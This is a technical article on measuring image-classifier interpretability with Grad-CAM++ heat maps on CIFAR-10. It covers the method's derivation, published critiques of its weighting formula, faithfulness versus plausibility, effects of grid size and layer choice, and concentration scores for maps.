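# Measuring the interpretability of image classifiers with Grad-CAM++ on CIFAR-10

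## What is being measured: the image, the map, the method and the network

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "ship". Most classifiers today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from those weights why a particular photograph was classified as a ship. The Grad-CAM++ technique partly explains this by producing a heat map, an overlay that marks some regions of the photograph as more important to the classifier's output than others. Researchers reduce these maps to numbers, average them over many photographs, and use the results to call one network more interpretable than another. They often do this on CIFAR-10, a public collection of very small photographs.

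An average of this kind depends on the photographs, the individual maps, the method that made the maps and the network, but the researcher wants to talk only about the network.

### The images

Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels, 6,000 for each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The training set has 50,000 images and the test set has 10,000, with exactly 1,000 test images per class. In the binary version, each record contains only one byte for the label and 3,072 bytes for the pixels (32 × 32 positions with three colour values each). The records don't mark where the object is, so anyone who wants to compare a heat map with the object's outline must get the outlines from another source. The students who selected the images had instructions to keep only pictures with one prominent object of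 the class, but not to reject a picture for a cluttered background. A CIFAR-10 image therefore usually has one obvious subject, often with a lot of background around it.

Researchers use such tiny pictures mostly because they require little computation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019), which studied how consistent the scores for heat maps are, used CIFAR-10 partly because its size allowed many experiments in a reasonable time. Training has become much faster since. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, reached 94% test accuracy, roughly what a person achieves, in 3.29 seconds, compared with about five minutes for a standard ResNet-18 (a common mid-sized network). Fulcrum, in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, reports a newer record of 1.828 seconds on the same type of processor, using a training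 procedure that the AI model Claude Fable 5 improved.

Fast training matters here because two networks with the same design and training data still turn out slightly different. Jordan puts the typical standard deviation in accuracy between runs at 0.14 percentage points, and calculates that confirming an improvement of 0.02 points takes about 133 runs. That is 11.1 hours of computing at five minutes a run, or 7.3 minutes with the fast procedure. Heat-map scores will also vary between runs, and researchers have to measure by how much. A researcher who compares one trained copy of network A with one trained copy of network B cannot tell a difference between the designs from a difference between two runs, and networks train quickly enough on CIFAR-10 that computing time is a weak reason not to train more copies.

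### From pixels to a class score

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The results for one filter, arranged by position, form a grid called a feature map. Its numbers, called activations, are high where the picture resembles the pattern in the filter. A layer has many filters, and each filter's feature map is one channel of the layer. The next layer's filters run over these feature maps instead of the pixels, so later layers can respond to combinations of simpler patterns. Between layers the network usually replaces negative activations with zero, an operation called ReLU.

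Pooling makes the feature maps smaller. Max pooling, the common version, keeps only the largest number in each 2×2 block of a feature map, which halves the map's height and width. Birchfield's *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook whose preface credits an AI model with most of the writing, gives the usual rule of thumb of doubling the number of channels after each pooling step. The network ends up with many feature maps that each hold little spatial detail.

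The size of a network's last feature maps limits how much detail a heat map can show. Jordan gives the typical sequence of feature map sizes on CIFAR-10 as 32×32, 16×16, 8×8 and 4×4, and Grad-CAM++ normally uses the last of these. A heat map for a CIFAR-10 image may therefore contain only sixteen separate numbers, one for each 8×8 block of pixels, however smooth it looks after software enlarges it to fit the picture. Each activation also depends on pixels outside its block, because the filters overlap. Jordan's own fast network shrinks its feature maps to 3×3, which would leave nine numbers.

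From the last feature maps, many networks get to an answer in two short steps. Global average pooling replaces each feature map by its mean. A final linear layer then multiplies each mean by a weight and adds up the products, once per class with a different set of weights. The sum for a class is its class score, written $S_c$ for class $c$. Class scores can be any size and can be negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

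$$p_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

Suppose that a network gives a photograph a class score of 4 for ship, 2 for airplane and 0 for each of the other eight classes. The exponentials of these scores are about 54.6, 7.4 and 1 for each of the other eight, so the probability of ship, which is the network's confidence in that class, is 54.6/70.0, or 78%. If the airplane score rises to 4 and the ship score stays the same, confidence in ship drops to 47%. A change to the picture can therefore change the class score or the confidence without changing the other. Grad-CAM++ usually starts from the class score, while many of the metrics that test a map by hiding parts of the image measure changes in confidence.

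The last quantity needed is the gradient of a class score with respect to an activation, which is the rate at which the score changes as that activation changes and everything else is held fixed. For example, in a network that ends with global average pooling, a 4×4 feature map might have a weight of 3.2 for ship. Raising one of its sixteen activations by 1 raises the map's mean by 1/16 and the ship score by 3.2/16 = 0.2, so the gradient is 0.2 for each of the sixteen activations.

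Further back in the network, the calculation passes through ReLUs, which can make the gradient misleading. Molnar's *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, illustrates this with a unit that has two inputs, each with weight −1, and a constant of 1. Its output is max(0, 1 − a − b). If a and b are both 1, the output is 0, and a small change to either input leaves it at 0, so both gradients are zero. Yet switching both inputs off would raise the output to 1. Because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes, it does not establish what would happen if a whole region of the picture disappeared, which is closer to what most people mean when they ask what a region contributed.

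### One map, a method of making maps, or a network

A saliency map, or heat map, is an array that gives each region of an image a number for its supposed importance to a classifier's output. The importance is only supposed because there are many methods for computing it and they disagree. Molnar divides them into methods that alter parts of the image and measure the effect on the output, and methods that compute gradients. Grad-CAM is a gradient method. It weights each feature map of the last convolutional layer by its average gradient, adds the weighted maps together and discards negative values. Grad-CAM++ is a later version of Grad-CAM that weights the feature maps differently.

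A score for heat maps can rate a single map of one photograph, a method or a network. Researchers choose between Grad-CAM++ and its rivals by comparing methods on a fixed network, whereas rating networks requires a fixed method. Tomsett and colleagues distinguish rating a method from rating one map, and point out that people who act on individual outputs need a rating of the individual map, while the usual scores describe the method on average. Their experiments compared four methods and an edge detector on one CIFAR-10 network. A claim that network A is more interpretable than network B depends on comparing networks instead, and a score that ranks methods well does not necessarily rank networks well.

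An invented example shows how easily the three get mixed up. A researcher outlines a ship in a test photograph, makes a heat map, and measures the share of the map's total importance that falls inside the outline. The share is 0.2, which is low. The researcher then averages the share over all ship images, tries another method on the same network, and tries the first method on another network. The table gives three possible sets of results.

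| Source of the low score | This photograph | All ships, same method and network | All ships, another method | All ships, another network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The map | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The method | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| The network | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

If the problem is with the map, this one photograph is unusual, perhaps because the ship is half out of the frame. If the problem is with the method, the network may depend sensibly on the ships while the method keeps assigning importance to the wrong place. In the bottom row, the maps may be correct, and the network depends on something other than the ship.

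Real results are rarely this clear. For example, Grad-CAM++ might score 0.2 on one network and 0.7 on another, while a different method scores 0.7 on both. The low score may be due to Grad-CAM++ working poorly with the first network's design. A study that uses only Grad-CAM++ would have only the first two scores, and would report that the second network is more interpretable. Comparing networks therefore assumes that the method works equally well on all of them, and running it on more photographs does not test that assumption.

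### A ship, or the water around it

The low score in the example also depends on the choice of what to measure. The share of a map that falls on the ship measures plausibility, which is the degree to which a map looks right to a person, rather than faithfulness, which is the degree to which a map reflects what the network's output depends on.

A classifier might recognise ships by the water around them. It would still predict "ship" if the ship were removed from the picture and only the sea remained, but not if the ship were on a trailer in a car park. A heat map that highlights the water is faithful to this classifier, although nearly everyone who sees it will find it implausible. A map that highlights the hull looks excellent but is wrong about what the network uses. A researcher who favours maps that highlight the hull will therefore prefer the wrong one, and may then praise the classifier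 for relying on the hull.

Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, mention one such classifier, which recognised boats by the presence of water and trains by the presence of rails. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, investigated a similar case with horses. They compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 ordinary-sized photographs, using a different heat-map method, layer-wise relevance propagation. Both classifiers were accurate. The deep neural network's map of a horse picture highlighted the horse and rider, but the map for the other classifier, an older type of model, highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a small tag naming their source.

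That second map looks absurd and would have scored low for plausibility. But when Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older model's output for "horse" fell considerably, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older model changed its prediction from car to horse. These tests showed that the map was faithful, which closer inspection of the map could not have done.

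Without such a test, a strange map is ambiguous. Molnar shows a photograph of a dog beside a book, which a network labelled "greyhound" with 35% confidence. Grad-CAM highlighted only the book. Molnar says this makes no sense, which is a fair judgement of plausibility, but the network may have used the book, or its edges, in some way that nobody would guess. Molnar admits that there is no ground truth to check the maps against.

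There is some evidence that backgrounds matter on CIFAR-10 itself. Chiu, Chen and Ma (2022), in *Better May Not Be Fairer*, sorted the test images by background colour into eight groups, seven colours and "others", and trained a ResNet-18. Its accuracy within a class varied with the background, with especially large drops in the worst groups for airplanes, birds and deer. Neither more varied training images nor pretraining on a much larger dataset removed the effect. Chiu and colleagues conclude that the network relies on background colour. That is probably part of the explanation, but their evidence supports it less firmly than they suggest. Birds may be harder to make out against green leaves than against the sky, for people as well as networks. The groups are also small. With 1,000 test images per class, they average 125 images each, and at 95% accuracy a group of that size has a standard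 error of about two percentage points, so the worst of eight will look somewhat bad by chance alone. Still, the finding is reason enough not to assume that a faithful map on CIFAR-10 must highlight the object.

### Consistent scores and correct ones

A score can lack reliability or validity, two terms from psychological testing. Reliability is how consistent the score is across images, settings and versions of the same measure, and validity is whether it measures what its users say it measures.

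Tomsett and colleagues note that a valid score has to be reliable, but a reliable score need not be valid. For example, someone could score each map by the share of its importance in the four central cells of the 4×4 grid and call the result faithfulness. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so the score might well be similar from one ship to the next. But a blob painted in the centre of every picture without running the network would get the highest possible score, so the score would not be a valid measure of faithfulness.

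## How Grad-CAM++ computes a heat map

Grad-CAM++ computes a heat map from the feature maps of one layer of the network and the gradients of one class score with respect to those feature maps. It builds on two earlier methods, CAM and Grad-CAM. All three add up weighted feature maps and differ mainly in how they calculate the weights.

### CAM and Grad-CAM

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced CAM, short for class activation mapping, for networks that end with global average pooling and a linear layer. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of channel $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$ of the map grid, $Z$ the number of cells in the grid, and $m_k$ the mean of feature map $k$. If the linear layer multiplies $m_k$ by $w_k$ for the class in question, the class score is

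$$S_c = \sum_k w_k m_k = \sum_{i,j} \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij} \right)$$

apart from a constant that many linear layers add. The left-hand sum divides the score among the channels, and the right-hand sum divides the same score among the cells. CAM's heat map consists of the amounts for the cells. (Zhou and colleagues work with totals instead of means, which makes all their amounts larger by the factor $Z$.) If the class score for ship is 7 and the cells over the hull add up to 5, then 5 of the 7 points come from those cells. This is exact bookkeeping, although it goes back only as far as the last feature maps.

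Networks with more layers between the last feature maps and the class score have no single $w_k$ to use. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced it with an average gradient. Write $g^k_{ij}$ for the gradient of the class score with respect to $A^k_{ij}$. Then the channel weight $\beta_k$ and the heat map $L_{ij}$ are

$$\beta_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \beta_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

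On the kind of network CAM requires, the gradient is $w_k/Z$ in every cell, as in the earlier example where a weight of 3.2 and sixteen cells gave 0.2. The average is therefore also $w_k/Z$, so Grad-CAM produces the same map as CAM. On other networks, the amounts may not add up to the class score, because a gradient describes only small changes.

Selvaraju and colleagues set negative cells to zero because those cells probably belong to other classes in the picture. When they left this step out of Grad-CAM and used the maps to draw boxes around objects in ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary-sized photographs in 1,000 classes, the error rate rose from 59.65% to 74.98%.

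### The weights in Grad-CAM++

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, saw two faults in Grad-CAM. If a picture contains several objects of the same class, the map may highlight only some of them, and if it contains one object, the map may cover only part of it. They blamed the plain average. A channel that responds to a small object, or to a small part of a large one, has a non-zero gradient in few cells, so its average gradient is low and its contribution fades from the map. (The several-objects fault should rarely matter on CIFAR-10, where the pictures usually have one prominent object.)

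Their replacement is a weighted sum over the positive gradients only:

$$\beta_k = \sum_{i,j} \alpha^k_{ij}\, \max(0,\ g^k_{ij})$$

To find the coefficients $\alpha$, they start from CAM's bookkeeping and require that the channel weights, multiplied by the totals of the feature maps, add up to the network's output $Y$. They differentiate twice with respect to one activation and solve for $\alpha$:

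$$\alpha^k_{ij} = \frac{Y''}{2Y'' + Y'''\sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}}$$

Here $Y''$ and $Y'''$ are the second and third derivatives of $Y$ with respect to $A^k_{ij}$. The class score itself will not do for $Y$. In a network built from linear layers and ReLUs, the score changes along straight lines as one activation changes, so both derivatives are zero and the formula gives 0/0. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore take $Y = e^{S_c}$, whose second and third derivatives are $e^{S_c}g^2$ and $e^{S_c}g^3$. The exponential cancels, and dividing through by $g^2$ leaves

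$$\alpha^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + g^k_{ij}\sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}}$$

Where the gradient is zero, the usual implementations set $\alpha$ to zero. Although the formula for $\alpha$ contains higher derivatives, the method needs only the ordinary gradients that Grad-CAM already uses, and it takes about as long to run as Grad-CAM.

### From the weights to a picture

As in Grad-CAM, the next step is to add up the weighted feature maps and set negative cells to zero. In Grad-CAM++, however, setting negative cells to zero usually changes nothing. The last feature maps normally come out of a ReLU, so no activation is negative. Wherever the gradient is positive, $\alpha$ then lies between 0 and 1/2, so no channel weight is negative either, and the sum has no negative cells. Grad-CAM++ can therefore detect only how much a region supports the class, while Grad-CAM can also detect when the evidence in a region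 counts against the class on balance.

The program then normalises the map, usually by the min–max rule. It subtracts the map's lowest value from every cell and divides by the difference between the highest and lowest values, so that the map runs from 0 to 1. This removes any factor common to the whole map, including the $e^{S_c}$ that appears in the gradients if one differentiates $Y$ instead of $S_c$. It also removes any sign of how strong the evidence was, so the map for a ship that the network barely recognises has the same peak as the map for an obvious one. The min–max rule also stretches an almost flat map, with values between 0.98 and 1.00, to run from 0 to 1, whereas dividing by the maximum alone would leave it looking flat.

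Finally, the program enlarges the map to the size of the image, typically by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a distance-weighted average of the nearest cells. On a 4×4 grid over a 32×32 image, the centres of neighbouring cells are eight pixels apart. If one cell has the value 1 and its neighbour 0, the interpolation adds a smooth fade across a quarter of the image's width that the network did not produce.

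### An example with 80 cells

Chattopadhyay and colleagues illustrate their idea with an invented network that has three feature maps of 80 cells each. One map has 15 active cells, another has 4 and the last has 2. The activation and the gradient are both 1 in the active cells and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM's weights are therefore 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the maps with few active cells nearly vanish from the heat map.

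To correct this, the Grad-CAM++ paper suggests dividing each positive gradient by the sum of the gradients in its feature map. The weights become 15/15, 4/4 and 2/2, so all the parts of the object show up equally. The paper then derives a different formula, which is the one software uses. For the feature map with 15 active cells, this closed form gives $\alpha = 1/(2+15)$ in each active cell, and thus a weight of 15/17. The other two weights are 4/6 and 2/4, so the three weights are much closer than before but still unequal.

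Even this equalizing effect depends on the large gradients in the example. If a feature map has $n$ active cells, each with an activation of 1 and a gradient of $s$, its weight is $ns/(2+ns)$. Maps with different values of $n$ get nearly equal weights only when $ns$ is much greater than 2. When $ns$ is much less than 2, the weights are roughly proportional to $n$, as in Grad-CAM.

| Active cells | Grad-CAM | Suggested repair | Closed form, gradient 1 | Closed form, gradient 0.01 |
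|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.188 | 1 | 0.882 | 0.0698 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.0196 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.0099 |
| Largest weight ÷ smallest | 7.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 7.0 |

Measurements on a real network suggest that the last column is the realistic one.

### Lerma and Lucas's critique

Lerma and Lucas (2022) report those measurements in *Grad-CAM++ Is Equivalent to Grad-CAM with Positive Gradients*, where they object to both the derivation and the resulting formula.

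The derivation starts from one equation per class. For a layer with 512 channels and a 4×4 grid, that equation has 8,192 unknown coefficients, and infinitely many choices of them would satisfy it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues get a unique answer only by differentiating as though the coefficients were constants, although they depend on the activations. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving $\alpha x = x^2$ by differentiating both sides as though $\alpha$ were constant, which gives $\alpha = 2x$ instead of the correct answer, $\alpha = x$. They also show that the differentiation would be wrong even if the coefficients were constant, because it leaves out terms that link different cells and channels.

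The exponential is arbitrary as well. Chattopadhyay and colleagues need a smooth function of the class score, and $e^{\lambda S_c}$ is just as smooth for any positive $\lambda$. It leads to

$$\alpha^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + \lambda\, g^k_{ij}\sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}}$$

and nothing in the derivation favours $\lambda = 1$. The choice is not a technicality. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, all the coefficients approach 1/2, and the method becomes Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed. As $\lambda$ grows, the weights in the 80-cell example approach equality, which is what Chattopadhyay and colleagues wanted in the first place. Doubling $\lambda$ has the same effect on the normalised map as doubling all the network's class scores. Two networks that rank the classes identically for every picture, but with scores on different scales, will therefore get identical Grad-CAM maps and different Grad-CAM++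 maps.

I don't think the faulty derivation alone is strong evidence against the formula, since one can work well for reasons its inventors did not know.

Lerma and Lucas also measured $g\sum A$ in VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and found that most values for a sample picture lay between −0.2 and 0.15. These are small next to the 2 in the denominator, so the coefficients stayed close to 1/2, and the pattern held across 10,000 ImageNet-style photographs. If every coefficient is about 1/2, the weighting reduces to a constant factor, which normalisation removes. The result is Grad-CAM with positive gradients only, which Lerma and Lucas call Grad-CAM+. They note that some software already computes this version under the name Grad-CAM.

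To compare the methods, they multiplied each picture by its normalised heat map, fed the darkened picture back to the network, and recorded the confidence in the correct class. For each pair of methods, they took the geometric mean of the ratio of the two confidences over the 4,219 pictures that the network had classified correctly with more than 50% confidence. The mean ratio was 1.24 for Grad-CAM++ relative to Grad-CAM, but it was also 1.16 for Grad-CAM+ relative to Grad-CAM. For Grad-CAM++ relative to Grad-CAM+, it was only 1.06, or 1.01 when the gradients came from the probabilities after the softmax instead of the class scores.

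This supports the claim that positive gradients account for most of the improvement, as does the original paper's finding that Grad-CAM++ performed worse than Grad-CAM without them. "Equivalent" is a little strong, though, because the coefficients account for nearly a third of the improvement on a logarithmic scale in the usual version, which uses class scores. The ratio also varied considerably between pictures in that version. Its natural logarithm had a standard deviation of 0.41, or a factor of about 1.5, compared with only 0.11 in the version that uses probabilities.

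### When the coefficients blow up

Lerma and Lucas also call the formula numerically unstable because its denominator, $2 + g\sum A$, can come close to zero. Across the 10,000 photographs, they found coefficients as extreme as −1,398,101.4 and 559,240.56. One such coefficient in a channel's weight would outweigh the rest of the map.

When feature maps come out of a ReLU, the very large coefficients produced by a near-zero denominator never reach the heat map. The denominator is near zero only if $g\sum A$ is near −2, and since the total activation cannot be negative, the gradient $g$ must be. Grad-CAM++ multiplies each coefficient by $\max(0, g)$, which is zero for a negative gradient. The remaining coefficients all lie between 0 and 1/2. A denominator of exactly zero can still cause a problem, because a computer that multiplies infinity by zero gets an undefined result, but programs can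 prevent this by adding a small constant.

The protection disappears when activations can be negative, because the total activation may then be negative where the gradient is positive. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana et al., 2026) tested thirteen heat-map methods on eight networks and measured how much the maps changed when the picture changed slightly. On ResNet-50, a convolutional network, Grad-CAM++ scored 0.189 and Grad-CAM 0.273, where lower is more stable. On ViT-B/16, a transformer, which relates all parts of a picture to one another instead of sliding filters across it, Grad-CAM++ scored 17.18 and Grad-CAM 1.94. A few pictures caused most of this instability. In a second run on 100 pictures, the median for Grad-CAM++ was 2.0 and the worst value was 523.

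Nishankar and colleagues also attribute the instability to a denominator that passes through zero, which they say happens because attention connects every part of the picture. If the program uses the closed form, negative activations are a necessary part of the explanation but not a sufficient one, since the two methods were about equally stable on Swin-B, another transformer, at 0.206 and 0.204. The criticism hardly applies to the convolutional networks that most people train on CIFAR-10, as long as the researcher takes the feature maps after the ReLU.

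### Global average pooling on CIFAR-10

Many CIFAR-10 networks, including the usual ResNets, end with global average pooling and a linear layer. For the last feature maps of such a network, Grad-CAM++ simplifies considerably. The gradient is $w_k/Z$ in every cell of channel $k$, and the total activation is $Zm_k$, so their product is $w_k m_k$. This is the channel's contribution to the class score. The coefficient is the same in all $Z$ cells, and adding them up gives

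$$\beta_k = \frac{\max(0,\ w_k)}{2 + w_k m_k}$$

The cell-by-cell weighting that was meant to distinguish Grad-CAM++ from Grad-CAM therefore has no effect within a channel. Grad-CAM++ differs only in that it drops every channel that lowers the class score and reduces the weight of the others according to how much they contribute.

The reduction in each coefficient is usually slight. If 50 channels contributed equally to a class score of 15, each would contribute 0.3, and its coefficient would be 1/2.3 instead of 1/2, which is 13% smaller. If more channels contributed equally to the same score, the reduction would be smaller. Dropping channels can change the map much more than this reduction does.

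Suppose a 4×4 grid has three channels, each with an activation of 4 in four cells and 0 elsewhere, so each channel's mean is 1. The first channel responds to the hull and has a weight of 2 for ship. The other two are active in the same four cells of water. One responds to waves and has a weight of 1. The other responds to plain blue, which is more typical of airplane pictures, and has a weight of −1. The ship score is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2.

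| Method | Hull cells | Water cells | Water cells after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM+ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

In Grad-CAM's map, the four hull cells add up to 2, which is the class score. The water cells are zero, and setting their activations to zero would indeed leave the score at 2. In the Grad-CAM++ map, the water is two-thirds as important as the hull. The cells add up to 13.3, and rescaling them to add up to 2 would not recover Grad-CAM's division of the score, because the proportions of hull and water have changed too. The map can reasonably be used to see where there is any evidence for the class, even if other evidence in the same place outweighs it. But a reader who reads it as a division of the class score, as CAM's map was, will conclude that this network relies heavily on water.

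The difference between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ depends on the network's design. *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (Farvardin and Chapman, 2026) describes a network, tested on CIFAR-10 and other datasets, that gives each class its own group of feature maps and averages them in the final step. No channel counts against any class, so Grad-CAM++ drops none and differs from Grad-CAM only by the slight reduction. In an ordinary ResNet, it may drop a large share of the channels. The same Grad-CAM++ formula therefore departs from the channels' exact contributions to the class score by different amounts in the two networks.

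Several rival methods also give identical maps at this layer. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that most methods in this family give each channel a single number, with HiResCAM as an exception because it multiplies gradients and activations cell by cell before adding up the channels. XGrad-CAM averages the gradients, using the activations as weights. If the gradient is constant within each channel, HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM give the same map as Grad-CAM, and LayerCAM, which multiplies activations by positive gradients cell by cell, gives the same map as Grad-CAM+. *Smooth Grad-CAM++* (Omeiza, Speakman and colleagues, 2019) averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the picture. At this layer the gradient is $w_k/Z$ for every picture, noisy or not, so averaging does not change it. If several of these methods agree on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, the agreement follows from the algebra and does not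 confirm that the map is right.

With global average pooling, the class score is a weighted sum of the last activations, so the gradient correctly predicts the effect of a change of any size in them. In general, a gradient describes only small changes, which *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of the field, counts as the weakness of gradient methods. This weakness still applies to everything between the pixels and the last feature maps, which none of these methods examines.

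The choice of software can affect the heat map more than the choice between published methods. In the source code of TorchCAM, a Python library (copyright 2020–2023), the line that should divide by the denominator changes only a temporary copy of the numbers, which the program does not store. If the code runs as written, the coefficient is $g^2$ instead of $1/(2+g\sum A)$, and the channel weight is the sum of the cubed positive gradients. A channel with twice the weight for ship then counts eight times as much. In the example above, the water would score 0.125 instead of 0.67, and the researcher would report either value as a Grad-CAM++ result.

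### The map grid and the choice of layer

The network's layers determine the size of the grid. In the standard formula, given by Omeiza and colleagues, a layer with filters of width $F$, $P$ pixels of padding on each side and a step of $S$ turns an input of width $H$ into a feature map of width $(H - F + 2P)/S + 1$, rounded down where necessary.

ResNet-18 has two common versions. The one for CIFAR-10 begins with 3×3 filters that move one pixel at a time, which produces feature maps with the usual widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4. The one for ImageNet begins with 7×7 filters that move two pixels at a time, followed by a pooling step that halves the width again. It reduces a 224-pixel-wide image to widths of 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7, and a 32-pixel-wide image to 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

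When the map grid is a single cell, dividing it by its maximum gives 1 for the whole picture, and the min–max rule gives 0/0. The network may still classify well and the program may still print a coloured square, but the square contains no information about location. People who use an ImageNet network on CIFAR-10 can avoid this by first enlarging the pictures to 224×224, which yields a 7×7 grid with cells about 4.6 original pixels wide. The maps will look finer than those from a 4×4 grid, although enlarging the pictures adds no detail to them. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has a 2×2 grid on 32-pixel pictures, so three networks trained on the same images may have maps with 4, 16 and 49 cells.

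A finer grid seems to help locate objects. Zhou and colleagues removed some of the last layers from GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, and added a new convolutional layer, which gave a 14×14 grid instead of 7×7. Localization error fell from 60.09% to 56.40%, although classification error rose from 31.9% to 35.0%. They credit the finer grid, which is plausible, but the modified network also differed in other ways. In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay and colleagues say that CIFAR-10 images leave "little spatial bandwidth" for explanations, and they used larger photographs for a further experiment.

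The map is even less precise than its sixteen cells suggest, because each activation depends on pixels far outside its own 8×8 block. In the CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18, an activation in the last layer can depend on a region 109 pixels across, more than three times the width of the picture, so every cell can respond to every pixel. The pixels near the block probably matter most, but Grad-CAM++ does not check this.

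A researcher could get more cells by using an earlier layer, such as the one with an 8×8 grid one stage before the end. Selvaraju and colleagues found that, on ImageNet networks, maps from progressively earlier layers were worse at locating the object. They explain that earlier layers respond to local patterns that matter mainly to the next layer. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, a map from an earlier layer also loses its exact relation to the class score, because the gradient is no longer constant within a channel.

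The usual advice to use the last convolutional layer is ambiguous. In tf-keras-vis, another Python library, *Source code for tf_keras_vis.gradcam_plus_plus* looks for that layer by default. In a ResNet, the last convolution is followed by a rescaling step, the addition of activations that bypassed the previous layers, and a ReLU. Feature maps taken directly after the convolution lack the bypassed activations and can be negative, so the coefficients can still become very large. Using the whole block's output, after the ReLU, avoids both problems.

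### The class and the output to explain

Every map explains one class. For a photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues show that the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlights the flat lower part. Chattopadhyay and colleagues explain the class that the network predicted, as do Nishankar and colleagues. MONAI, a library for medical images, does the same unless the user specifies a class. Explaining the correct class instead changes which class is explained for 500 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images if the network has 95% accuracy, and for 1,000 if it has 90%. A comparison of two networks that uses their predicted classes sometimes compares one network's map for "cat" with the other's map for "dog". Using the correct class avoids this mismatch but includes maps for classes that a network did not predict. Restricting the comparison to images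 that both networks classify correctly avoids both problems but leaves out the harder images.

The researcher also has to choose whether the method uses the gradients of the class score or of the confidence. The class score is the standard choice, but it is partly arbitrary. Adding the same number to a channel's weight for all ten classes changes all ten class scores by the same amount for a given picture, so the softmax gives the same probabilities as before. In the example with the hull and the water, adding 2 to the weights of the plain-blue channel changes its weight for ship from −1 to 1. The network's answers and confidence stay the same for every picture, but the water becomes as important as the hull in the Grad-CAM map and more important in the Grad-CAM++ map, where the water is at 1 and the hull is at 0.75.

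The example shows that classifiers that behave identically can produce different maps, although ordinary training probably keeps this problem small. The usual training rule changes a channel's weights for the different classes in ways that cancel out, so their sum stays close to its small starting value. Many researchers also use a penalty that shrinks all weights towards zero.

Gradients of the confidence avoid the problem, because they depend on how the evidence for one class compares with that for the others. But they almost vanish when the network is nearly certain. The gradient of the confidence $p$ with respect to its own class score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.17 at 78% confidence and 0.001 at 99.9%. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) reports that Grad-CAM maps turned almost completely dark when the output approached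 1, and that normalising such tiny numbers gave unreliable results. It suggests removing the softmax layer. The class score is the safer choice for an accurate CIFAR-10 network, which is nearly certain about most of its test images.

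## Scores for concentration and for overlap with the object

A concentration score measures how few regions hold most of a heat map's total importance, and computing it requires only the map. An overlap score measures how well the map coincides with the object, so it also requires someone to mark where the object is.

### Concentration on a 4×4 grid

Suppose a map has $n$ cells with values $x_1, \dots, x_n$, none of them negative. Let $L_1$ be the sum of the values and $L_2$ the square root of the sum of their squares. One common concentration score, sparseness, is

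$$\text{sparseness} = 1 - \frac{L_1}{\sqrt{n}\,L_2}$$

The sparseness of a map with $n$ cells is $1 - L_1/(\sqrt{n}\,L_2)$, where the fraction is the mean of the cells divided by their root mean square. The fraction is 1 if all the cells are equal, so a uniform map gets a sparseness of 0, and it falls as the values become more uneven. On a 4×4 grid, $\sqrt{n}$ is 4. If one cell has the value 1 and the rest are 0, both $L_1$ and $L_2$ are 1 and the sparseness is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. If four cells have the value 1 and the rest are 0, $L_1$ is 4 and $L_2$ is 2, so the sparseness is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5.

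The maximum is $1 - 1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of grid cells. It is 0.875 for an 8×8 grid, 0.75 for a 4×4 grid, and 0.5 for the 2×2 grid that VGG-16 produces on CIFAR-10 pictures. For a grid with a single cell it is 0, regardless of the network.

The Hoyer measure, from *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, removes this ceiling by rescaling the score so that a single hot cell always gets 1:

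$$\text{Hoyer} = \frac{\sqrt{n} - L_1/L_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, starts by sorting the cells from lowest to highest. If $x_{(k)}$ is the $k$th value in that order, then

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{x_{(k)}}{L_1}\cdot\frac{n-k+0.5}{n}$$

For $m$ equal hot cells on an otherwise empty grid of $n$ cells, the index is $1 - m/n$. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018), which applied the index to heat maps, gives the value for one hot cell as 1, but the formula gives 1 − 1/16 = 0.94 on a 4×4 grid. The difference is negligible for a map with thousands of pixels.

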